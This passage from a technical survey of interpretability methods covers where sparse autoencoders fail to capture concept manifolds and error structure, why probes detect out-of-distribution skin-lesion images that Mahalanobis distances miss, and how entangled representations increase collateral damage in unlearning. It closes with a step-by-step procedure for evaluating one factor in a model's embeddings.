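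Curved concepts make single features harder to interpret. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that autoencoders typically cover a curve with a redundant mixture of narrow and broad features, and that no single feature reveals its shape. Raising one feature can also move the embedding off the curve. They recommend grouping features by how often they are active together, because grouping them by direction, as in the weekday search, can miss curves. Curvature probably does not explain the low compactness in Mueller and colleagues' test, where each concept had at most four values.

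### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an embedding perfectly. If the error is incompressible noise, ignoring it does little harm, but if the error contains structure, a concept missing from the autoencoder's features may still be in the embedding.

Noise is likely to end up in the error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that a Top-K autoencoder can capture only a small fraction of variation that is spread evenly over many directions. For example, if an embedding has equal Gaussian noise in 1,024 directions and the dictionary has one feature per direction, the ten largest features capture only about 8% of the noise variance, and the rest goes into the error.

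Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, also found signs of missed structure. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 embeddings from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to predict an autoencoder's error, and the error's squared length, from the embedding. On 97,000 other embeddings, the maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder, and in most cases over 70% of the variance of its squared length. Large autoencoders also did badly on the same words as small ones. Engels and colleagues conclude that autoencoders mostly fail to learn certain large subspaces.

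Linear prediction cannot distinguish structure from noise, though. If static filled 100 directions of an embedding and the autoencoder ignored them, the error would be a perfect linear function of the embedding. Training new autoencoders on the error is more informative. The part of the error that the embedding predicts linearly was slightly easier to rebuild than the remainder, with 54% of its variance unexplained compared with 59%, and its features were slightly easier to interpret, by about five points.

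The remainder stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, so a bigger dictionary is unlikely to remove it. Adding either part of the error back to the rebuilt embedding improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the remainder is not noise that the model ignores.

Some of the missing structure comes from differences between the training data and the test data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) tested autoencoders on computer code after they had been trained on web text, and found that their errors contained information about whitespace that the dictionary could usefully have captured.

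A small reconstruction error does not guarantee the right features either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many Top-K autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct embeddings that vary along a single direction. One solution uses two features tilted away from the true direction on opposite sides, so their sideways components cancel. If each is tilted by 80 degrees, removing one leaves an error almost three times as long as the original embedding.

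Training the same probe on the original and rebuilt embeddings directly tests whether the autoencoder has kept a known factor. If the probe does much worse on the rebuilt embeddings, the autoencoder has lost the factor or made it harder to read. Probing only the error can mislead, because rebuilt embeddings tend to be about 10% shorter than the originals and the error can then contain a faint copy of factors that the autoencoder captured.

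### Information that a probe can read but distances miss

Probes and distances can disagree on medical images, as they did for the F with 64 noise dimensions. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied networks that classify skin lesions. Ideally, such a network flags images unlike those it was trained on. A common way to detect these images is to measure the distance from an image's embedding to the average embedding of the nearest known class. The Mahalanobis distance does this after rescaling each direction by its typical spread.

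Tran's networks learned lesion types from the ISIC 2018 image collection. Training also pushed them to make images from a second collection, PAD-UFES-20, indistinguishable from those in the first. Another penalty, at strength 0, 1 or 5, separated lesion information from context information. Tran tested 13 trained networks, each with a 16-dimensional lesion embedding.

The table shows how well each method distinguished the two collections, measured by AUROC, the chance that a random PAD-UFES image gets a higher score than a random ISIC image. Guessing gives 0.5. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance within classes, shows how much the penalty changed the geometry.

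| | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 76 | 560 | 5,330 |
| Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression), AUROC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Random-forest probe, AUROC | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Seven other scoring rules also failed, with averages between 0.39 and 0.45. One of them, which uses the classifier's confidence instead of distances, rose from 0.43 to 0.51 at the strongest penalty, but Tran treats this as a hint to follow up, not as a counterexample.

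The distance scores fell below 0.5 because images from the second collection looked more typical than those from the first. Reversing the rule would raise the scores to about 0.6, but knowing to do so requires labelled images from the new source. Only the probes had such labels, which may explain part of the gap between them and the distance rules. All 13 networks were also trained to hide the difference between these two collections, so the results may not apply to images from other sources. The results also don't show that the separation penalty caused the failure, since the distance scores were equally poor without it.

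In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) found that language models with more separated representations lost less of their other knowledge when made to forget biology. They trained six models on Wikipedia and, for a share of the training steps that varied between models, confined what the model learned from biology articles to a small set of parameters. This moved the embeddings of biology articles further from those of other articles, which they could measure using only topic labels. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model. For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third.

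### A procedure for one factor

1. Choose a factor that an edit can change on its own, such as the weekday in a sentence or the hue of a photograph. List other concepts to monitor, and check that the edit leaves no trace that would reveal the factor's value.
2. Take a few hundred natural inputs, or contexts, and make one version of each per factor value. Keep all versions of a context together when splitting the data, so that the test contexts are new to the probe.
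3. Measure the scatter of the embeddings for each factor value, before and after subtracting the context averages. The difference shows how much the context shifts all the values together.
4. Train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the embeddings without subtracting anything, since a single new input has no matched versions to average. Repeat this on the rebuilt embeddings if a sparse autoencoder is involved.
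5. Intervene by moving the embedding from one factor value to another. Report the effect on the model's output for the chosen factor and for every monitored concept. Copying in the whole layer from the matched input gives an approximate upper limit, and a random move of equal length gives a baseline.
6. Run a null encoder with the same number of dimensions and examples through every probe and score, and report its results next to the real ones. For features from a sparse autoencoder, add an autoencoder with a frozen random dictionary.
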